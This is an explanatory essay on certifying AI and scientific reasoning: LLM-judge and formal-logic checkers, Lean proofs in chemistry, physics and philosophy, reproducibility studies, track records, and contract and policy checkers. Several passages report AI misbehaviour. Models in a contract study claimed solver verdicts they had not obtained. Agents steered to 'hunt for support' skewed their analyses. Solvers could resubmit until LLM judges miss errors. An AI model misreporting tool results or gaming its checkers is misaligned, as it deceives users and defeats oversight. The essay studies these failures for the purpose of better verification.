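That is a large improvement, but a vote among repeated answers might do as well. The researchers had the solver answer each question eight times, which used about as much output text as one run of Theoria, and accepted an answer only if all eight agreed. This also covered 35 percent of the questions, and 29 of the 35 answers were right, a precision of 82.9 percent. Theoria's precision was 4.8 percentage points higher, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test doesn't show which method is better. With 30 attempts per question, a vote reached 92.7 percent precision at 41 percent coverage and used about one and a half times as many tokens in total as Theoria.

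The small models often failed before their reasoning was judged. In a separate test, 67 of 88 completed runs ended before any step reached a judge, and in 52 of those 67 the formalizer had produced an invalid record. A common mistake was to put a fact's label in the slot for the answer. Someone who saw only that Theoria had declined might conclude that it had found a flaw in the argument, when the formalizer had only filled in the record incorrectly.

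Added conventions are another weak point. Of the 105 answers Theoria certified, 54 used no added conventions, and 52 of these were right. The other 51 relied on at least one, and 40 of these were right. The two groups contain different questions, so the conventions may not have caused the errors, but some conventions look risky. Setting the speed of light to 1 in a relativity calculation is ordinary practice, but the convention in one record changed a question about high-energy physics by restricting it to quantum field theories.

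Gupta and colleagues also had two outside models, one from the GPT family and one from the Claude family, judge whether the certified arguments were valid without seeing the answer key. Depending on how the researchers combined the verdicts, these auditors accepted between 61 and 68 percent of the 105 arguments, although 87.6 percent of the answers were right. The GPT auditor rejected 25 arguments that had reached the right answer. Some of these objections may be unfair, since the auditors read a shortened version of each record. But if most of them are right, the reasoning is much less reliable than the precision figure suggests.

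### Is such a record a certificate?

A Theoria record is not a certificate in the strict sense, because its checker is not sound. The judges have certified wrong answers, and nobody can prove that they will reject the next one. Certified precision is an average over test questions, measured on records from a formalizer meant to be accurate. A solver that kept submitting versions until one passed would be selecting for errors the judges miss. Theoria's repair loop already gives a wrong answer several chances to pass.

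VeriCoT comes closer, because Z3's result is strong evidence that the formulas follow from the formal premises, and anyone can rerun the test. But the test certifies only the relation between the formulas. Language models and the people who read the premises still have to judge whether the formulas match the prose and whether the premises are true.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes this kind of dependence explicit. In its system, a model compares each claim in an answer with the source documents, and Lean then proves a statement about the verdicts, for example that the contradicted claims stay below a set limit. The certificate lists the model's verdicts as assumptions. A Theoria record could support a similar certificate, proving that the conclusion follows if every judge was right. That certificate would be sound, but it would not show that the judges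 were right, which is where most of the doubt lies.

As with proof kernels, adding judges reduces this doubt only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. In the strongest configuration Gupta and colleagues tested, Qwen3-14B solved the problem, judged the steps and decided which objections were pedantic. If the model's version of a theorem lacks a necessary condition, it may misuse the theorem in its answer and then approve the citation as a judge. Asking the same model again is unlikely to help. Certified precision was 75.4 percent when Qwen3-14B filled every role and 74.1 percent with judges from a different model family, but the second figure comes from a smaller set of accepted answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much sharing a model matters.

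Agreement between judges is also hard to interpret. The GPT and Claude auditors gave the same verdict on 46 of the 57 arguments both had read. No human expert checked the verdicts, so both auditors may usually have been right, or they may have learned some of the same mistakes. The open-weight models tried as auditors accepted about 90 percent of the arguments and agreed on which to reject hardly more often than chance. Two models that could reliably recognize a bad argument would have rejected more of the same ones.

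A step-by-step record is useful even without soundness, because it allows checks that a confidence score for the whole answer does not. When an answer turns out to be wrong, the user can look for the step that failed. A specialist can also check the one citation in their field without reading the rest.

### Errors that no single step contains

Some errors leave every step looking correct. Suppose the question asks for the probability of at most one head in three coin tosses, and the first state records it as "at least one head". The calculation then correctly gives 7/8, but the answer to the original question is 1/2. Theoria's judge for the first state will probably catch such an obvious misreading. Saldivar and Slivinski concede that subtler ones can go unnoticed, just as a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem can pass a check in Lean.

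A word can also change its meaning between steps:

1. A trial found that the drug lowers blood pressure significantly.
2. The guideline recommends drugs that lower blood pressure significantly.
3. The guideline therefore recommends this drug.

In the trial report, "significantly" means that the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may be tiny. In the guideline, it means that the effect is large enough to matter to patients. The citations for the first two steps are accurate, and the third step would follow if the word meant the same thing in both, so a judge who looks at one step at a time has little reason to object. Translation into logic would expose the error if the translator used a different symbol for each meaning. But VeriCoT's translator first tries to express each step with the symbols it already has, which makes it more likely to use one symbol for both meanings.

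These tests also don't show how well the approach works for questions without a fixed answer. Theoria certified nine answers in the humanities and social sciences, and all nine were right, but each question had a short answer that a grader could compare with a key. No question required Theoria to defend an interpretation of a poem or explain why a war began. Experimental science raises a different difficulty, because the labels "citation" and "computation" poorly describe a step that rests on data. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest adding kinds of justification for measurements, statistical inferences and the assumptions behind a model.

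## What can be certified in a scientific claim

A conclusion that rests on data usually combines several kinds of support. Suppose a chemist reports that one gram of a new porous powder has a surface area of 1,000 square metres. She cooled the powder, let in nitrogen at increasing pressures and recorded how much stuck to it. Her conclusion has four parts. The first is the derivation of an equation from assumptions about how gas molecules stick to a surface. The second is a computation that fits the equation to her readings to get the area. The third is the readings themselves, which are the data. The fourth is the inference that this powder behaves as the equation assumes and that the next batch will too.

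A formal proof can certify the derivation. The code and the readings together can certify the computation, because anyone can use them to run it again. The best available support for the data is a record of where they came from. Nothing certifies the step from the result to a claim about the world, though a record of successful predictions can partly substitute for a certificate.

### Derivations in chemistry

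The chemist's equation comes from BET theory, which Brunauer, Emmett and Teller published in 1938. In *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022), Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues used Lean to check the derivations of BET and of an older, simpler theory by Irving Langmuir.

Langmuir assumed that a surface has identical sites, each with room for one molecule. Molecules land at the rate k₁PS, where P is the pressure and S the density of empty sites. They leave at the rate k₂A, where A is the density of occupied sites. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, so A = KPS with K = k₁/k₂. The occupied share of the surface is then

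A/(S + A) = KPS/(S + KPS) = KP/(1 + KP)

The last step divides by S, and the definition of K divides by k₂. The Lean theorem therefore lists "S is not 0" and "k₂ is not 0" among its premises. Written derivations usually leave such conditions unstated. This care is useful in practice because mistakes in written derivations can go unnoticed. The manuscript that Bobbin and colleagues first submitted had a typo in the written derivation, which neither they nor the peer reviewers noticed, but a reader did.

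The BET theory allows molecules to pile up in layers, and its derivation had a less trivial gap. The 1938 paper equates a constant of the theory with the pressure at which the gas condenses. The researchers had trouble expressing its argument for this in Lean, so they proved a related result and made the equality a premise. A reader who doubts the equality can see exactly where the derivation depends on it.

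When one of the researchers described the BET proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate". The proof can be correct even if the theory is inaccurate, because the theory's premises are approximations that often fail for real materials. A controller's safety certificate likewise depends on how well the equations describe the machine.

### A false theorem about Higgs fields

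Formalization can also show that a published derivation is wrong. The standard theory of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a field with two complex components, and a popular extension adds a second. The extended model's potential gives the energy for each combination of field values. Physicists call the potential stable if this energy has a lower bound, since otherwise there is no state of lowest energy. A widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gives a test for stability. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, chose this paper as routine material for a physics library and expected no errors in it.

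The potential V depends on a direction k, which is a vector (k₁, k₂, k₃) of length at most 1, and on a positive number K:

V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)

The model's constants determine the functions J₂ and J₄. A potential V passes the 2006 test if, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. Passing guarantees that V has a lower bound in each direction, but it doesn't guarantee the single bound for all directions that stability requires.

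Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It passes the test, because J₄ is zero only if k₁ is 1, and then k₂ has to be 0. Where J₂ is negative and J₄ positive, the lowest value of V is −J₂²/(4J₄). Three directions are enough to see the problem:

| Direction k | J₂ | J₄ | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4/5, −3/5, 0) | −3/5 | 1/25 | −2.25 |
| (12/13, −5/13, 0) | −5/13 | 1/169 | −6.25 |
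| (24/25, −7/25, 0) | −7/25 | 1/625 | −12.25 |

Directions still closer to (1, 0, 0) give lower values without limit, so the potential is unstable. Lean accepts the proof that the potential passes the test but is unstable, so the main theorem of the 2006 paper is false. Tooby-Smith also proved a correct test, which requires that J₄ is never negative and that a single constant c satisfies J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative.

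To his knowledge, this is the first non-trivial error anyone has found in a physics paper through formalization. He expects it to do little damage, since it affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many later authors consider only the part of the potential that J₄ describes. He is more worried that the error turned up in one of the first physics research papers anyone tried to formalize. A single case can't establish an error rate, but models that translate proofs into Lean could now make a larger survey feasible. Even a correct theorem about this potential wouldn't show whether a second Higgs doublet exists.

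### Running the computation again

A checker for a computation runs the author's code on the author's data and compares the result with the published number. If they match, this code produces the published number from these data, however careless or dishonest the author was. Some programs use random numbers or behave slightly differently on other hardware, so the checker may have to allow a small difference.

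Most published analyses have not come with what such a checker needs. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and could get the authors' data for only 144. They tested 143 papers, including some for which they rebuilt the dataset from other sources, and found that 53.6 percent were precisely reproducible, meaning every statistic they checked matched. Including papers whose effects were within 15 percent of the published ones raises the share to 73.5 percent.

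Reproducibility depended heavily on what researchers had shared. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 77 percent of papers with both data and code were precisely reproducible, compared with 11 percent of those whose dataset had to be rebuilt from public sources.

AI agents can do much of this work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have "effectively saturated" an older benchmark for rerunning released code, and introduces a harder one. An agent receives a machine learning paper with any released materials, and has to set up the software and obtain one particular result. The best agent succeeded on 41 percent of papers that came with code, data and a trained model. For papers without released code, the best rate was 15 percent. These rates probably understate what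 agents can do, because the four agents tested were not the strongest available and failed attempts used on average only 29 percent of the computing time allowed.

Other sciences are harder still. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) set 93 tasks in 12 research areas, and the best of ten agent configurations fully reproduced 14 percent of them. A failure is weak evidence against the paper, because the agent may have made the mistake. The agent may also misread a good result. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), agents that were given finished outputs and only had to judge whether these supported the claim succeeded in 36 to 45 percent of cases.

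Running a calculation can expose problems that reading does not. The agent in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) tried to reproduce 111 papers in computational physics. Without being asked to criticize them, it raised substantive concerns about the methods of roughly 42 percent. It raised 85 of its 88 criticisms only after it had run a calculation.

### One dataset, several answers

A successful rerun doesn't show that the analysis was sensible. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same records of trading in a large investment fund from 2015 to 2024. One task was to estimate how trading volume had changed, and "volume" can mean either shares or dollars. Agents that counted shares agreed closely with one another, as did agents that counted dollars. Both groups computed correctly, but their answers were very different, and the choice between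 shares and dollars explained 95 percent of the variation.

The researchers then had agents reanalyse ten published studies in management, finance and economics. The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten. They also listed other defensible ways to do each analysis, removed those that a separate agent judged invalid, and ran the rest. In one study, the main conclusion kept its direction and statistical significance in 78 percent of the valid analyses. In two others, it did so in none. Experts might dispute some of these figures because agents decided which analyses were valid. Human analysts also disagree with each other. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed the data of each of 100 studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74 percent of the reanalyses and the opposite one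 in 2 percent. Most of the rest were inconclusive.

This freedom is dangerous when the solver wants a particular answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets with AI agents. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to hunt for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, but the instructions still shifted the results among those it approved. A solver could run a hundred analyses and hand over the most convenient one, and anyone who reran it would get the same number. A better certificate would include every analysis that passed a test fixed in advance.

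### Where the data came from

An instrument can attach a digital signature to each reading, and a checker can confirm that nobody has changed the file since. This rules out some kinds of fraud. But the chemist's readings could carry valid signatures even if her pressure gauge was badly calibrated or someone had swapped two jars of powder, and no examination of the file can rule out either problem.

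The usual remedy is to collect new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 published claims by repeating studies behind them, usually with samples large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. It found a statistically significant result in the same direction for 151 (55.1 percent). According to the Center for Open Science, the effects in the new studies were on average less than half as large as in the originals. A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false, because the people or circumstances may have differed. A successful one makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance, but both results could be wrong if both teams used the same flawed questionnaire.

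### Popper's asymmetry

Even perfect data cover only what somebody has observed. In 1934 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that observations can refute a universal law but can never prove one. Take the law that every planet moves as Newton's theory of gravity predicts:

1. The law covers all planets at all times, including many that nobody has observed.
2. People can make only finitely many observations, and each reports on an observed case.
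3. All these reports could be true even if some unobserved planet departs from the prediction. They therefore don't entail the law.
4. If the law is true, no planet ever departs from the prediction.
5. A single true report of a planet that does depart from it therefore entails that the law is false.

Mathematics has the same imbalance, but mathematicians can sometimes prove a claim about infinitely many cases from axioms. Deriving the law about planets from more general laws of physics would require support for those laws, and the same argument applies to them.

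The argument doesn't cover every scientific claim. One can check every case of a generalization about a short, complete list, such as the moons a certain telescope has photographed. The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists, because one specimen proves that a species exists, while no finite search of the wild strictly rules it out. Statistical claims fit neither pattern. No number of heart attacks among a drug's users strictly contradicts the claim that the drug halves the risk of a heart attack, though a large number makes the claim very improbable.

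Popper also denied that passing tests makes a law more probable, which is harder to accept. Engineers building a bridge trust a well-tested equation more than an untested one, and it is unclear why they should if past tests give no evidence about the future.

### Duhem's objection

Step 5 requires a true report that a planet departs from the prediction. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that such a prediction never follows from a law alone. To calculate the path of Uranus from Newton's law, astronomers also had to assume the masses of the other planets, a complete list of the bodies that pull on Uranus, and the accuracy of their telescopes. If the law and these assumptions together imply an observation that doesn't occur, at least one of them is false. A checker can certify this conclusion, but logic doesn't determine which of them to give up.

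By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that the list of planets was complete. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury was also straying slightly, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but nobody ever found one. The two conflicts had looked alike, but Newton's law was at fault in Mercury's case, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the planet's path with a new theory of gravity.

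Popper held that scientists may rescue a law by changing an auxiliary assumption only if the change leads to new predictions that they can test. This rule excludes empty excuses, but both of Le Verrier's proposed planets satisfied it. It also doesn't settle how long astronomers should search for a missing planet before they blame the law. Duhem left such decisions to the "good sense" of physicists, which means relying on a judge.

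### Certified arithmetic, opposite conclusions

Many scientists use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable a hypothesis is given the data, rather than asking for proof or refutation. The calculation is easy to certify. Suppose a trial has ten matched pairs of patients, with one patient in each pair on a new drug and the other on a placebo, and the patient on the drug does better in eight pairs. For simplicity, assume that the patient on the drug does better with probability 3/4 if the drug works and 1/2 if it doesn't.

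The probability of these ten results in the order they occurred is (3/4)⁸ × (1/4)², or 6,561/4¹⁰, if the drug works. It is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1,024/4¹⁰, if it doesn't. The results are therefore 6,561/1,024, or about 6.4, times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't.

The theorem also needs a prior, the probability that the drug works before anyone looks at the trial. One analyst considers drugs that did well in similar early tests, half of which turned out to work. Another considers drugs for the same disease, of which one in 20 worked. Both counts are accurate, and the new drug belongs to both groups. Lean can check both calculations:

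```
example : (1/2 * 6561 : ℚ) /
    (1/2 * 6561 + 1/2 * 1024) = 6561 / 7585 := by norm_num
example : (1/20 * 6561 : ℚ) /
    (1/20 * 6561 + 19/20 * 1024) = 6561 / 26017 := by norm_num
```

The first result is 86.5 percent and the second 25.2 percent. One analyst concludes that the drug probably works and the other that it probably doesn't, and both have a valid proof of their arithmetic.

A more useful theorem would leave the prior open and establish that the drug is more likely than not to work if and only if the prior is above 1,024/7,585, or 13.5 percent. Readers who disagree about the drug could then see that they disagree about the prior. More data may also settle the matter. If ten further pairs split eight to two again, the two probabilities rise to 97.6 and 68.4 percent, and both analysts now think the drug is more likely than not to work.

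The two analysts converge because they agree on everything except the prior. Suppose the patients could recognize the drug by its bitter taste and reported feeling better because they expected to. More pairs would then make both analysts more confident in a conclusion that might be false, and the Lean proofs would still pass.

### A record of scored predictions

A user who can't get a certificate can ask how often the solver has been right about similar questions. That record is fair only if the solver commits to its predictions before it can know the outcomes and every prediction counts. Otherwise, a lucky solver can look skilled: if 64 solvers answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them gets all six right. Time stamps and simple arithmetic can certify the record, but not that the next prediction will be right.

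Microsoft published a record of this kind in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In its system, MAI-DxO, several AI agents act like a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system was right on 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians were right on 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

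If all mistakes are equally serious, someone who must send a hundred such cases to either the system or a generalist should choose the system, because its average score is higher. But the system got about 52 of the 304 cases wrong, and a patient can't tell from its overall score whether their own diagnosis is wrong.

If the 304 cases were a random sample from a larger population of cases, a standard statistical calculation puts the system's average accuracy on that population between about 79 and 87 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The calculation can be certified, but its result depends on the assumption of random sampling. Published cases may not represent hospital patients, because journals tend to publish unusual cases in which doctors eventually found the answer, while most hospital patients have more ordinary illnesses and some never get a firm diagnosis.

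The comparison with doctors is also limited. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, but they took no part in it, as Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should provide more relevant evidence.

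### Hurricanes, and when a record stops applying

Hurricane forecasts are easier to score, because forecasters publish them in advance and everyone can see within days where the storm went. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that can give an extra day of warning. In September, Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model had so far predicted 2026 storm tracks better than every other publicly available model and the US National Hurricane Center. The comparison came from a former branch chief of the center, so it didn't depend on DeepMind's own scoring.

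*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that for Hurricane Isaias in October, conventional models at first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin. This single success is much weaker evidence than the season's record. Even a dozen correct forecasts for Isaias would not count as a dozen independent successes, since whatever made the first one right probably helped the others.

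A good record is a strong reason for forecasters to give this model more weight, but it doesn't show a family in Pensacola that tomorrow's forecast is right. If they can leave with little trouble and staying could kill them, they should leave even when the best model predicts the storm will miss them.

A record also applies only to the system that produced it. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), Lowry warns against crediting other AI models with DeepMind's success. The same caution applies to a new version released under the old name. MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a hospital that ran it on a cheaper model could not assume it would reach 83 percent.

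An unchanged system can become less accurate when conditions change. A forecasting model learns from past storms, and a warmer ocean may produce storms unlike any of them. A diagnostic system may do badly when a new disease appears. Its users may notice only after a run of errors, because the old successes remain in the average. If a system was right in 900 of its first 1,000 cases and is wrong in all of the next 50, its overall score falls only from 90 to 86 percent. Scoring recent cases separately would reveal the change much sooner.

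For some questions, the outcome comes too late to score the answer. Geologists who predict how a store of nuclear waste will behave over ten thousand years can test their model only over much shorter periods. A good record over those periods is useful, but relying on the model beyond them requires assuming that the rock will keep behaving as the model predicts.

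## Law, policy and the humanities

A checker can test whether the conclusion of an argument about God or the meaning of a poem follows from its premises, even though no later event will show who was right, as one would with a hurricane forecast. Philosophers have used checkers on arguments for the existence of God for more than a decade.

### Gödel's argument for the existence of God

In 1970 Kurt Gödel sketched an argument that there must be a being with every "positive" property. He gave axioms for positive properties but hardly discussed what they are. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, checked a version by the logician Dana Scott, which has five axioms:

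1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

An essence of a thing is one of its properties that necessarily implies all the others. A thing exists necessarily, in Gödel's sense, if each of its essences must have an instance.

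The proof first shows that every positive property can have an instance. If a positive property could not have one, it would necessarily imply every property, including its own negation, because nothing could be a counterexample. The negation would then be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1. Since being God-like is positive, a God-like being is possible.

A God-like being has only positive properties, because if it had one that was not positive, the negation would be positive and it would have that too, which is a contradiction. By axiom 4, its properties are positive in every possible world, meaning every way things could have been, so anything God-like must have them all. Being God-like is therefore an essence of any God-like being, and by axiom 5 that essence must have an instance. So if one possible world contains a God-like being, every world that is possible from there contains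 one. Our world is one of these if possibility works in both directions, and the same reasoning applies to every other world.

Automated provers found proofs of the theorems, and the researchers also formalized the argument in Coq and Isabelle. They used Nitpick, a program that searches for structures in which given formulas are true, to confirm that the axioms are consistent. This is a weak result, because even a trivial structure can satisfy the axioms. Suppose a universe contains only a single pebble and could not have been otherwise, and a property counts as positive if the pebble has it. Then all five axioms are true, and the pebble is God-like.

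The consistency check was still worth doing, because Gödel's own version is inconsistent. His definition of a thing's essence does not require the thing to have the property. A property that nothing can have therefore counts as an essence of everything, since it trivially implies every other property. Necessary existence requires every essence of a thing to have an instance, so nothing could exist necessarily. This contradicts Gödel's assumptions, under which necessary existence is a positive property and positive properties can have instances. Scott's version includes the missing condition, which scholars think Gödel left out by mistake.

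Scott's axioms have their own unwelcome consequence, which philosophers call modal collapse, that all truths are necessary. If it rained in Lisbon this morning, a God-like being has the property of being such that it rained in Lisbon this morning. Its essence necessarily implies this property, and every possible world contains a God-like being, so it rained in Lisbon this morning in every possible world. The same reasoning applies to any other truth. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, calls modal collapse the best-known objection to the argument, but also cites Kovač, who argues that Gödel intended it.

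*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) moves a later and larger study of the argument from Isabelle to Lean. Benzmüller produced the proofs with Claude, and a program confirmed that 548 statements matched the originals. Lean lists the same five axioms for the proofs of God's necessary existence and of modal collapse, together with the assumption that if one world is possible relative to another, the reverse also holds. Anyone who accepts the premises for God's necessary existence must therefore also accept modal collapse. Lean also accepts a proof, from correspondingly negated axioms, that a being with only non-positive properties necessarily exists.

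The computer has established what follows from the premises. Someone convinced of them now has a valid argument for God's existence, but someone who thinks that it might not have rained in Lisbon can argue validly against them. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo write that discussing the axioms "remains a human responsibility".

Even the formal results can depend on how someone reads Gödel's text. In a talk in July 2026, Benzmüller suggested that AI systems might help settle three questions the study had left open, and first proofs of some of them followed within a day. But one set of answers in *Proofs Without Nominals* relies on Gödel's footnote that a combination of "any number" of positive properties is positive, and applies it to a combination of no properties. Benzmüller finds this too easy to be convincing and prefers to require at least two different properties. In one variant of the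 argument, that reading makes a God-like being impossible until someone adjusts another definition. Lean can check the proofs under either reading, but it can't determine what Gödel meant.

### When a premise assumes the conclusion

An older argument comes from Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote in the eleventh century that God is that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta formalized the argument with three premises. In 2011 they reported that the automated prover Prover9 had found a proof of God's existence from just one of them. That premise is that if the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived does not exist, then something greater than it can be conceived.

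The other premises were unnecessary because this one already implies what the proof needs from them. In Oppenheimer and Zalta's logic, a phrase like "the largest prime" refers to nothing, and every simple statement about it is false. If g referred to nothing, "g exists" and "something is greater than g" would both be false, so the premise would fail. Anyone who accepts the premise therefore already accepts that g refers to something conceivable. By definition nothing conceivable is greater than g, so the premise can be true only if g exists.

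The computer scientist John Rushby used a proof assistant to check whether such premises beg the question by assuming what they are supposed to prove. Under one of his three criteria, a premise begs the question if it is equivalent to the conclusion once the other premises are granted. Anselm's premise meets this criterion if we grant that g refers to something. In 2018 Rushby reported that at least one of the three applied to every formalization of Anselm's argument he had examined.

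A prover can test for this equivalence, but the criterion also flags harmless arguments. One example is "If the baker is in, the shutters are up; the shutters are down; so the baker is out." Given that the shutters are down, the first premise is equivalent to the conclusion, but a neighbour who has watched the shop for years can know that premise before looking at the shutters this morning. Nobody has comparable experience of greatest conceivable beings. The test identifies a premise that needs independent support, and people still have to judge whether it has any.

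### Spinoza's missing step

Spinoza claims in his *Ethics* that no two substances share an attribute, such as thought or extension. Jonathan Bennett objected in 1984 that Spinoza's argument shows at most that two substances can't have all their attributes in common. Michael Della Rocca replied in 2008 that Spinoza also relies on the principle that everything has a sufficient reason, so something must explain the difference between any two substances, and only an attribute could.

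Nakamura (2026), in *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4*, added a version of this principle to a formalization of Spinoza's axioms. Lean then accepted a six-line proof that substances with exactly the same attributes are identical. Spinoza's stronger claim, that two different substances can't share any attribute, doesn't follow, because there is a four-element structure in which all these axioms are true and two different substances share an attribute. A substance with thought and extension and another with only thought differ in an attribute, as the principle requires, but they still share thought.

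This settles what follows from one set of formal axioms. A stronger version of the principle might be enough, and commentators can still disagree about which principles Spinoza accepted.

Models can now draft such reconstructions. *ReviewScore* (2025) describes a system that turns objections in peer reviews into premises and conclusions, and has a solver check that each conclusion follows. The system reconstructs every argument as valid, adding premises where necessary. Any argument can be made valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". Validity therefore doesn't separate good objections from bad ones, so a reader has to examine the premises and ask whether the original author would accept them.

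Models are less reliable at that second task. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated reconstructed arguments into logic with 99.0 percent accuracy. Given two reconstructions of the same text, it correctly chose the more faithful one in 89.2 percent of 120 pairs.

### What a contract leaves unsaid

Contracts also rely on unstated premises. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested a model on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. The model had to decide whether each clause entails a statement about it, contradicts the statement or does neither.

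The labels in an existing dataset reflected how people would ordinarily interpret the clauses. The researchers relabelled examples by strict logic, and 89 of the 109 labels they changed moved to "neither". One clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". The parties may have disclosed it for a purpose that the agreement doesn't state, so the clause doesn't strictly entail, as it seems to, that the recipient may use the information only for stated purposes.

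Strict labels are also hard to assign. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of them, and a logician decided the rest. In one example, the clause requires the recipient to return all tangible information and destroy all electronic copies. The researchers say this contradicts the statement that the recipient may retain some information, but information the recipient remembers is neither tangible nor electronic, so the clause does not cover it.

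Wang and colleagues compared three methods. A model answered directly, or translated the texts into logic and then gave its own verdict on the formulas, or made the translation and left the verdict to the solver Z3. This is the share of correct answers:

| Model | Direct answer | Model judges formulas | Z3 judges formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
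| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

When the models answered directly, their most common mistake was to treat a statement as entailed when the clause didn't settle it. Claude did this in 20.3 percent of cases when answering directly and in 3.9 percent when Z3 determined the answer. Z3 doesn't fill gaps with plausible assumptions, so it returned "neither" more often. Some of these results were wrong because the translation had left out something the clause says. Broken code also contributed to Z3's low scores. After three repair attempts, 28.7 percent of Llama's programs and none of Claude's were still unusable.

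The models that judged the formulas themselves were instructed to get the verdict by running the solver. They often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" as if they had run it, when the solver, Z3, returned "neither". The rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen, or 28.6 percent for Qwen excluding its invalid programs. A model's report that a solver approved its answer is only another claim, so the user has to run the solver to check it.

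A solver can read a contract too strictly. Wang and colleagues note that people normally understand contractual duties to exclude illegal acts, even if the contract doesn't say so. A solver that lacks this assumption will answer a different question from the one a court would ask. The researchers suggest that solvers find the smallest set of added assumptions that would change the verdict, and that a lawyer decide whether to accept them. This division of labour seems right because the lawyer can consider a few specific questions instead of rechecking the whole contract.

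### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which people can then correct. Several models separately translate each answer into premises and a conclusion. The service approves the answer only if the translations agree and a solver proves the conclusion from the premises and the rules.

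In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says she can't afford it. Regular admission is $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits for $0.60 each, in multiples of five, and use them as dollars for up to half the fee, but the discount is then only 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to "the final expense".

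| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 + $23.125 = $32.125 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can afford the park if she buys credits, so the service declines to approve the chatbot's answer, which two Claude models from 2025 had accepted. But the calculation depends on reading "the final expense" as what the visitor spends. If it means the admission fee of $38.125, the tax is $3.81, the total is $35.94, and the chatbot's answer was right. The solver can't determine which reading is correct.

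An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4 percent, meaning the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would score 100 percent on this measure, and one that approved everything would score 67 percent on their benchmark. The service made 1,689 decisions, three for each of 563 answers. It approved 179 times, a coverage of 10.6 percent, and 169 of these approvals were right, a certified precision of 94.4 percent. It approved only 14.9 percent of the right answers.

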